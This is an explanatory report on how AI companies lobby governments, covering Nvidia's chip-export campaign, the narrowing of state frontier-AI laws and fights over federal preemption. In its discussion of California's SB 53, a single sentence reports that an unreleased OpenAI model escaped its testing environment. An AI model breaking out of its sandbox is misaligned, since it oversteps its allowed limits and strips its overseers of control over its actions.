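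*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) covers comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Of the 13,698 comments collected, the researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed duplicates from mass campaigns, which earlier research had found to have little measurable influence on final rules, leaving 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand.

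In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Businesses relied mostly on websites and cited far fewer research articles or laws. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, and 38 commenters of several kinds accounted for 55% of all self-citations.

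The law professor Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-funded companies gain an advantage in rulemaking by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments. But they counted citations, so they would have missed a developer's uncited description of how its own model behaved in a test. Their business category also includes every kind of company, so their finding is weak evidence about the few frontier developers.

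The study could not measure whether the comments changed anything, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. Research on other subjects is mixed. The study cites work by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But it also cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they referred to a comment. Love thinks agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect themselves in court.

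### Hiring between government and industry

A company that hires a former official gets someone who knows how a rule came about and whom to call about it. Officials still in government trust their former colleague and may hope for a similar job later. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

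Two other experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. O later co-founded the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

Companies can also fund staff positions inside government. Some congressional offices have used industry-funded staff with technical training. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that such expertise sometimes made an office less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. That could be because the staff share the industry's outlook, or because they can tell when a proposal would not work.

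The experts disagreed about how much these moves between government and industry mattered in AI policy. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret, because the people who had written the first rules would be in great demand. Contacts can also lose their value after an election. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia went looking for Democratic lobbyists after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026.

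### Direct access to leaders

The head of a leading AI company can often meet a president or minister without a lobbyist's help. The executive offers expertise, prestige and the prospect of a deal the politician can announce. One European expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some elected officials echoed executives' views because they wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House that their companies would regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement morally binding, according to Infobae. The promises resemble parts of the state laws on frontier AI, but the agreement does not give regulators the power to fine a company that breaks them.

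Access of this kind depends on a few personal relationships. It is most useful when one leader can decide alone, as an American president largely can on export controls, and less useful in Congress, where hundreds of members vote.

### Nvidia and chip exports to China

In 2025 Nvidia wanted permission to sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to customers in China. Its federal lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae, though *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts the 2025 total at $4.9 million. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Nvidia spent $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

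Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had cultivated a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

The Commerce Department approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or build servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military, according to a *New York Times* investigation. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The lobbying had changed the policy, but no chips were delivered under it for at least five months, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

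In a separate case, Commerce agents spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had smuggled restricted chips to China. According to the *Times*, Nvidia's legal team then contacted the agents, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure.

The scandal began on 29 October 2026, when the *Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her on 8 November and resigned four days later, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors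 to reconsider, and the board had reinstated him by 23 November.

Commerce tightened its policy during the same weeks. On 16 November it issued its interim rule on chips rented abroad, and a week later it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The timing suggests that the scandal led the department to act sooner, though an agency may work on a rule for months before publishing it.

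Members of both parties in Congress tried to go further than the department by adding chip restrictions to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence bill. Congress passes a version of this bill almost every year, so members often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. The proposed restrictions drew on four existing bills. One of these, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding restrictions. As of 1 December 2026, members were still circulating draft wording, and none of it had become law.

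Nvidia responded with new compliance measures, including a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. Huang was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, and Senate Democrats promised to investigate the company and the administration in the new Congress. Huang's relationship with Trump had helped him regain his job, but the president's intervention also gave Congress another reason to investigate.

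### Telling information from capture

Officials need information from the industry to regulate frontier AI well. Developers know what their models did in internal tests, and Nvidia knows who bought its chips. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable. A former congressional staffer they interviewed recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government experts on cybercrime, who mixed useful information with points that suited the company. Companies nearly always have something to gain, so having an interest in the outcome does not show whether a company is informing officials or capturing them.

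Wei and colleagues' definition suggests better tests. One is whether the outcome serves the public, which can be judged only if the rule's purpose is stated beforehand. Their interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, so a critic who chooses the goal afterwards can find capture almost anywhere. Another test is whether the company's contribution changed the outcome. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's preferences without this establishing capture. Officials may have reached the same view on their own. Successive drafts and dated meeting records are much better evidence.

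How an official handles the information also matters. She can ask whether someone independent has checked it, whether the company also disclosed facts that hurt its case, and whether its critics had a chance to reply.

Suppose a draft rule gives developers 24 hours to report an incident and explain its cause. A developer objects that finding the cause takes longer, and provides records of ten past incidents, including some that embarrass it. Outside engineers agree, and the final rule requires a report within 24 hours and an explanation within 15 days. The company has changed the rule in its own favour, but it has also informed the regulator, and the public still gets a prompt warning. If the agency instead drops the reporting duty after a private meeting, without letting anyone else examine the company's claims, regulatory capture is the more likely explanation.

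Officials can apply these tests only if they know enough to question what they hear. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for outside researchers. They also want civil society groups to have better access to the policy process. One interviewee thought the stage before the first draft was potentially the most important. Most interviewees doubted that disclosure requirements would be enough to curb industry influence.

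The evidence that lobbying influenced the H200 decision is fairly strong, because Huang lobbied for months and the policy then changed in Nvidia's favour. Whether the decision harmed the public is more disputed. Supporters of chip sales argue that a ban pushes Chinese developers toward Chinese suppliers, while opponents argue that the chips would strengthen China's military. The approvals for companies with military ties support the opponents' argument, but even if the decision was a mistake, that would not prove regulatory capture.

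In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's lawyers may have given the Commerce agents facts that justified sending the case elsewhere, or they may simply have persuaded the department to stop. Their correspondence and the department's reasons for the transfer would help show which happened, but both are missing.

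## How AI bills become narrower before they pass

The drafts of a bill show what changed and roughly when, so they are some of the best evidence of who influenced it. California, New York and Colorado each ended up with an AI law weaker than a version their legislature had already approved. Illinois copied much of the California and New York laws but added an audit requirement that both states had dropped.

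"Weaker" can mean several things, so it is more exact to compare bills on four measures: which firms they cover, what those firms must do, who can enforce the law, and the penalty for a violation. A narrow rule covers few firms, mostly requires disclosure, and lets firms decide whether to build or release a model. A bill can become narrower on one measure and broader on another, as happened in all three states.

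| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Developers of models that took over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train; large computing clusters | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Audits only above $500 million in annual revenue |
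| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, annual audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | Safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | Published safety practices, incident reports within 72 hours, annual audit from 2028 |
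| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The provisions on who enforces the rules changed least. All five texts rely on the state attorney general for enforcement, and none gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue.

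### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was narrowed before it reached the governor. In spring 2024, the bill defined covered models more broadly, and a model could qualify by a test other than the computing threshold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*. That August, Wiener accepted amendments and acknowledged that many addressed concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry, ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reports. The earlier text would have let the state sue a developer for negligent safety practices before any catastrophe, according to CoinGeek. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the attorney general could fine a developer for unsafe practices only if they had caused harm or created an imminent threat, though a court could still order the developer to comply.

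The concessions did not win over most critics. OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Newsom that it could damage California's "innovation economy", according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this. Leicht (2024) observed in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that opponents ranging from open-source-friendly academics to smaller companies had mostly continued to oppose the bill despite substantial changes.

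In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill for other reasons. He said it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether people would use a model in high-risk settings. He then asked a working group of academics and policy experts for a better approach, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their June 2025 report.

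SB 53 replaced most of SB 1047's mandates with disclosure. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. SB 53 instead requires them to follow the safety framework they publish. SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were and to be able to cut them off, but SB 53 puts no duties on compute providers. Anthropic supported the new bill, and in its letter it praised disclosure over the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." The letter appears in *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the final hearing.

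The same analysis lists 13 changes that lawmakers had made since the summer "to address opposition concerns". They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. For a developer just above that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The attorney general can no longer change by regulation which developers the law covers, and a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature. Contractors, including outside testers, lost their whistleblower protection. Most kinds of incident now count only if someone has been hurt. For example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, only if the theft leads to death or injury.

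Evidence about who asked for each change is patchy. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations thanked lawmakers for reducing the detail that developers would have to publish. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill*, citing Politico, attributes a similar change partly to the industry. The three associations still called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations, which they did not get. OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 contains only a limited version of that idea, which lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as its own.

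The audit duty, the fine and the revenue threshold are harder to trace. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the late changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener could not recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked for records, a legislative committee withheld its direct communications with Wiener's office under a legal exemption, according to the newspaper's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

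SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in two respects. It puts light duties, including incident reporting, on every developer above the computing threshold, whereas SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also allows a fine for failing to publish a required document, even if nobody has been hurt. But for violations that did cause harm, SB 1047's fines would have been far larger. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, they would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

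### New York: the RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act to require developers to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Lawmakers removed the audit and whistleblower provisions before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores explained that existing labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed in June 2025, still barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage.

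A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass agreed amendments, which gives the governor more influence over the wording than a simple veto would. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with the language of SB 53, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also described the replacement as nearly verbatim. Hochul signed the original bill that month and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

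Hochul got most of what she wanted. The amended bill dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes as perhaps the most significant change. It also cut fines by 90%. Hochul had reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but agreed to $3 million for repeat violations. The original bill had also required developers to report events that merely showed an increased risk, such as the theft of a model, whereas most of the incidents they must report under the amended text involve actual harm.

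Bores and his allies kept the 72-hour deadline and gained some provisions that neither SB 53 nor the original bill contained. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, requires large developers to file an ownership statement every two years and help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department can also write further reporting rules.

Some of the losses look smaller on a close reading. The original bill covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, but its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A company with a single cheap distilled model would therefore have been exempt even under the original bill. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources still complained that removing the distillation provision "let China off the hook", because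 the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly used the technique. The switch from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold matters more, since a well-funded developer can build a powerful model before it sells much. MultiState judges that both versions cover the most advanced developers.

The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Lapowsky. eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that industry groups that had held fundraisers for Hochul pressed for the changes. A super PAC with industry money also began advertising against Bores, who was running for Congress, and one of Lapowsky's sources thought this had scared the governor. Bores, on the other side, held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson denied that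 donations affected her decisions.

### Colorado's rewrite

Colorado's law applies to AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, so its costs fall on employers, lenders and hospitals as well as AI companies. The 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems and created a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful bias in an AI system's decisions. Its replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, removes that duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law covers only automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision, and requires notices, documentation and certain consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

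Holland & Knight (2026) report that the new law gives special treatment to health care organisations, insurers, lenders and schools that already follow certain federal rules. This could reflect lobbying by those sectors, but a legislator who wanted to avoid duplicate rules would have written something similar. The new law is stricter on liability in one way, because a company can no longer use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory use of AI tools.

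Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with "reservations", and attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the act in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The state's attorney general had also agreed not to enforce the act while legislators replaced it, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). Legislators were therefore choosing between a weaker law and one that a judge might strike down, so even those who liked the original had a reason to compromise. Polis signed the replacement before any court had decided the two lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast.

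### Illinois keeps the audit

Illinois modeled SB 315 on SB 53 and the RAISE Act and added annual audits by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to AnIntent (2026), which credits NBC News. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

The audit was fairly easy for developers to accept. It applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines are as low as New York's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a compliance audit. The auditor checks whether a company keeps its own safety commitments, so a developer with modest commitments can pass. Developers were already publishing such commitments in California. The audits don't start until 2028, and Skadden's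 *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this gives companies time to combine their preparations for all three states.

A delayed start alone cannot explain why the audit duty survived in Illinois, because California lawmakers removed audits that would not have started until 2030. Developers' public positions differed more clearly between the two states. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed the Illinois bill, while trade groups criticised it over liability, auditing standards and its effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. Because two of the largest developers supported the bill, the trade groups could hardly present their objections as the industry's common view. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before it passed, after lawmakers had removed the audit duty, and OpenAI had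 signalled its opposition to the state's plans.

Developer support is the most likely explanation, but the states also differ in other ways. None of the leading developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so the state's governor had less reason than Newsom to worry about companies leaving. Illinois legislators also had two laws to build on. Dougherty (2026) reports that they hoped to help set a national standard and estimated that the three states together make up about 40% of the American AI market.

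### The European Union: a binding law and a negotiated code

In 2023, while the EU was finishing the AI Act, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for general-purpose models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. Mistral, for which Cédric O was lobbying, was based in France, and Aleph Alpha, another of Europe's best-known developers, was based in Germany.

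The compromise that December kept binding duties but divided them into two levels. All providers of general-purpose models must supply documentation and respect copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and officials can also consider other criteria, such as how many people or businesses use a model. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European rules have broader coverage and larger penalties than any of the American ones. Leicht argues that to win these duties, safety advocates had to help rescue the whole act and became associated with its less popular parts.

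The argument then moved to the code of practice, which spells out how developers can meet the act's general duties. Independent experts drafted it between late 2024 and July 2025 with comments from hundreds of organisations, and model providers had separate workshops with the drafters. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks. The final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, but developers can skip this if they cannot find qualified evaluators or if their model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went further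 than the act.

These changes favoured developers, but the drafters also had a legal reason to stay within the terms of the act. The workshops show only that companies had good access to the drafters. The political mood was also shifting away from strict regulation. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive, and AI Now describes growing pressure to apply existing rules flexibly.

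### Why the texts shrank

Industry lobbying is one explanation for the narrowing. The drafts may also have had real technical problems, legislators and governors may have been cautious for their own reasons, and supporters may have settled for an achievable first step. These explanations imply different changes to particular provisions.

If a technical problem caused a change, the change should fix that problem and do little else. The Californian associations complained that a developer might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. Both California and New York addressed this by letting developers correct a report later, and New York kept its deadline at 72 hours. The shortage of qualified auditors was also a real problem, and lawmakers had delayed the audits so that an auditing industry could develop, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on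 Privacy and Consumer Protection. The shortage explains the delay but not the later decision to drop audits altogether. Lobbying is the best explanation for that decision, because the working group had favoured outside assessment and the committee's staff linked the removal to the bill's opponents.

The increase in the revenue threshold is harder to explain. Lawmakers raised it even though the working group had warned against sorting developers by size and the three associations had quoted that warning in their letter. Lawmakers may have wanted to protect start-ups, or smaller companies and their investors may have asked for protection in private. The associations may also have had a different aim from the one they stated, since arguing for wider coverage can increase the number of companies that dislike a bill.

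In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue, so coverage can't have been decisive. The duties and fines had changed much more, and so had the industry's attitude. Meta called the signed law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. This evidence counts against Newsom's stated objection, but it doesn't show that companies persuaded him, because a governor who was simply cautious about untested duties would have acted in the same way.

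The best evidence for official caution comes from New York. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local trade group, had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. If they were right, Hochul was doing more than passing on the group's requests. She may have disliked the bill herself or wanted to avoid a fight with the super PAC. But the sources were anonymous, Tech:NYC declined to comment, and other industry groups may have asked for more.

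If supporters choose a modest first step, their bill should be modest before opponents win any concessions. Senator Scott Wiener partly fits this pattern. His office presented SB 53 as a way to turn developers' voluntary commitments into law, and he left out SB 1047's release ban from the start. But he accepted the audit requirement after the working group's report and then lost it, so removing it was not part of his original plan.

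Leicht argues more broadly for starting with modest rules. Rules against future dangers impose costs at once and bring benefits only later, so pushing early for strict ones can unite opponents while gaining little. He would have put more effort into government institutions that build expertise until the risks are easier to see. Wiener's narrower law, SB 53, at least gave campaigners something to build on. Alex Goryachev (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it with monitoring during training and tighter cybersecurity rules. The month before, one of the company's unreleased models had escaped its testing environment.

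## How lobbying delays rules, and when delay fails

A company that fails to weaken a rule can still save money by postponing it. Its lobbying may also be more successful next time, since by then its industry could be richer and better connected. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes a race in which officials try to learn how to regulate a new technology before its industry becomes strong enough to stop them.

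### The race between learning and lobbying

Officials don't yet know the best rules for AI. If they did, Callander argues, they could impose them while the industry was small. People learn what a technology does to society mostly by using it, and that use also makes the industry grow. An official who waits for evidence may find the right rule only after she has lost the power to pass it.

Higher sales do not automatically make an industry politically stronger. According to Callander, an industry needs voters who depend on its firms for work or business, a message the public likes, money, and supporters who live where their votes count. The cryptocurrency industry used the market value of its largest firms to become the biggest contributor to the 2024 US elections. Frontier developers also have plenty of money, but they employ relatively few people and much of the public distrusts them, so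 their political strength may lag behind their market value.

Early entrants can also lobby for standards that favour their own technical methods over competitors'. Later companies then have a reason to copy those methods instead of trying better ones that the standards might exclude.

The case against early rules starts from the same lack of knowledge. The economist Joshua Gans, whose work Callander cites, examined when it is best to let AI spread despite the risks. If officials can discover harms only by watching people use the technology, they may do best to let it grow, and sometimes even to speed it up so that the evidence arrives sooner. A rule written before then could address the wrong danger or demand tests that nobody can perform. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's work supports more caution where researchers can study the harms in a laboratory, because officials can then hold the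 technology back while they learn. Officials can't rely on developers to tell them about the harms. Callander and H. Li found that companies hoping to profit from AI have reason to withhold what they know, and that competition makes this worse.

Whether to regulate early depends largely on whether officials can correct a mistake later. Callander expects this to get harder as the industry grows, which favours acting early. But a mistaken early rule may also be hard to remove, especially if the first companies have adapted to it and their competitors have not.

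Callander's main remedy is to decide who will regulate AI before deciding exactly how. Congress could create an AI agency, or give the job to an existing one, and let it write the details as evidence comes in. Congress could also keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most jobs and the most popular message, so that no single firm has everything it needs for political power. In the chapter, Callander offers an argument rather than data and pays little attention to the possibility that public opposition will grow along with the industry.

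### What a delay is worth

Each of the five firms in the earlier example stood to lose $200 million. Suppose this loss is $5 million a month over the 40 months each firm plans ahead, and the bill has a 60% chance of passing now. Each firm's expected cost is then 60% of $200 million, or $120 million.

Its lobbyists then get the vote postponed by ten months. Attention fades, and the chance of passage drops to 40%. The rule would now apply for only 30 of the 40 months and cost $150 million, so the expected cost is $60 million. The delay has saved the firm $60 million, which we can split into two parts:

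saving = p₀ × c × m + (p₀ − p₁) × c × (T − m)

Here c is the monthly cost, T is the planning period in months, m is the length of the delay in months, and p₀ and p₁ are the bill's chances of passing before and after the delay. The first part is the cost avoided during the ten-month delay, $30 million. The second is the benefit of facing a less popular bill afterwards, also $30 million.

If attention grows instead, the second part turns negative. At an 80% chance of passage, the expected cost is back at $120 million, so the firm has gained nothing by waiting. Above 80%, it would have done better to accept a vote at the start. Legislators under more pressure may also write a stricter rule. If the delayed version costs $6 million a month and has an 80% chance of passing, the firm's expected cost is $144 million, which is $24 million more than if it had not delayed.

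Delay also saves a firm less if the firm already does what the rule requires. For example, a developer that publishes a safety framework because California requires it saves little when Congress postpones the same requirement.

When developers seek federal preemption of state AI laws, delay helps their opponents rather than them. The state laws stay in force until Congress passes a preemption bill, so opponents only have to prevent a vote.

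### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The bill included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws, and the ban would have lasted the full ten years whether or not Congress wrote any.

Lobbyists for large technology companies pressed the Senate to keep the ban, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. One of them was Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs INCOMPAS, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported the ban.

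Companies had been less direct in writing. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compared the submissions they made to the federal government in 2025. The trade group TechNet suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, but Anthropic, one of its members, did not mention preemption. Neither did Microsoft, although Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the tax bill's moratorium as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

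The opposition included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws, and some worried that states would lose popular internet grants, Axios (2025) reported. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first agreed with the provision's sponsor, Ted Cruz, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt certain laws. She then abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in offering an amendment to remove the ban.

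The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Cruz himself voted for it, so not all 99 had opposed the ban from the start. Only six days earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) had treated the ban's inclusion as proof of the industry's growing influence in Washington. The industry got the ban into a very large bill while congressional leaders were assembling it, but lost once senators had to vote on the ban by itself. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, though the threat to state powers and grants would have bothered senators even if few voters had been paying attention.

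The attempt gained the developers no delay. California passed its frontier law that September.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. President Trump called for a ban on state AI rules in that bill or a separate one, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to strict AI regulation, committed $10 million to a three-week campaign.

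In *The Night Before Preemption*, written during that fight, Leicht argued that supporters of preemption were running out of time, while safety groups could wait. AI was becoming a mainstream political issue, and both regulation and its opponents' fear of being blamed for harms were likely to grow before the 2026 elections. Leicht also thought a leaked draft of an executive order was meant to push Congress into acting. Republicans who disliked preemption had no reason to hurry as long as they could tolerate the existing state laws, so the White House threatened them with something more disruptive.

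The threat did not work. An alliance ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, opposed the ban, and Congress left it out of the defence bill. The sponsors also had no public text for wavering members to support at the time of the leak.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported in June that Colorado's attorney general had threatened to sue and that the administration's effort had stalled in the courts.

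Pressure from the executive branch still caused some delay elsewhere. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit while legislators were replacing the state's AI act. In Utah, a House committee passed Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill without dissent, but the bill died in the state Senate after the White House letter arrived. The delay in Utah may be short. In June 2026 Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reports, and he plans to bring the bill back. The result may have had little to do with AI, but it puts him in line for a seat in the chamber that blocked his bill.

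On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework that had no legal force. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency, while EPIC, a civil liberties group, objected that it offered little protection. In July the Federal Trade Commission went further by proposing a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the statement was still a proposal.

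### The price of preemption rises

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, citing Anthropic's announcement of a model with powerful hacking abilities as a reason. On 4 June 2026, the two representatives released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

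For three years, the bipartisan AI draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. They could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

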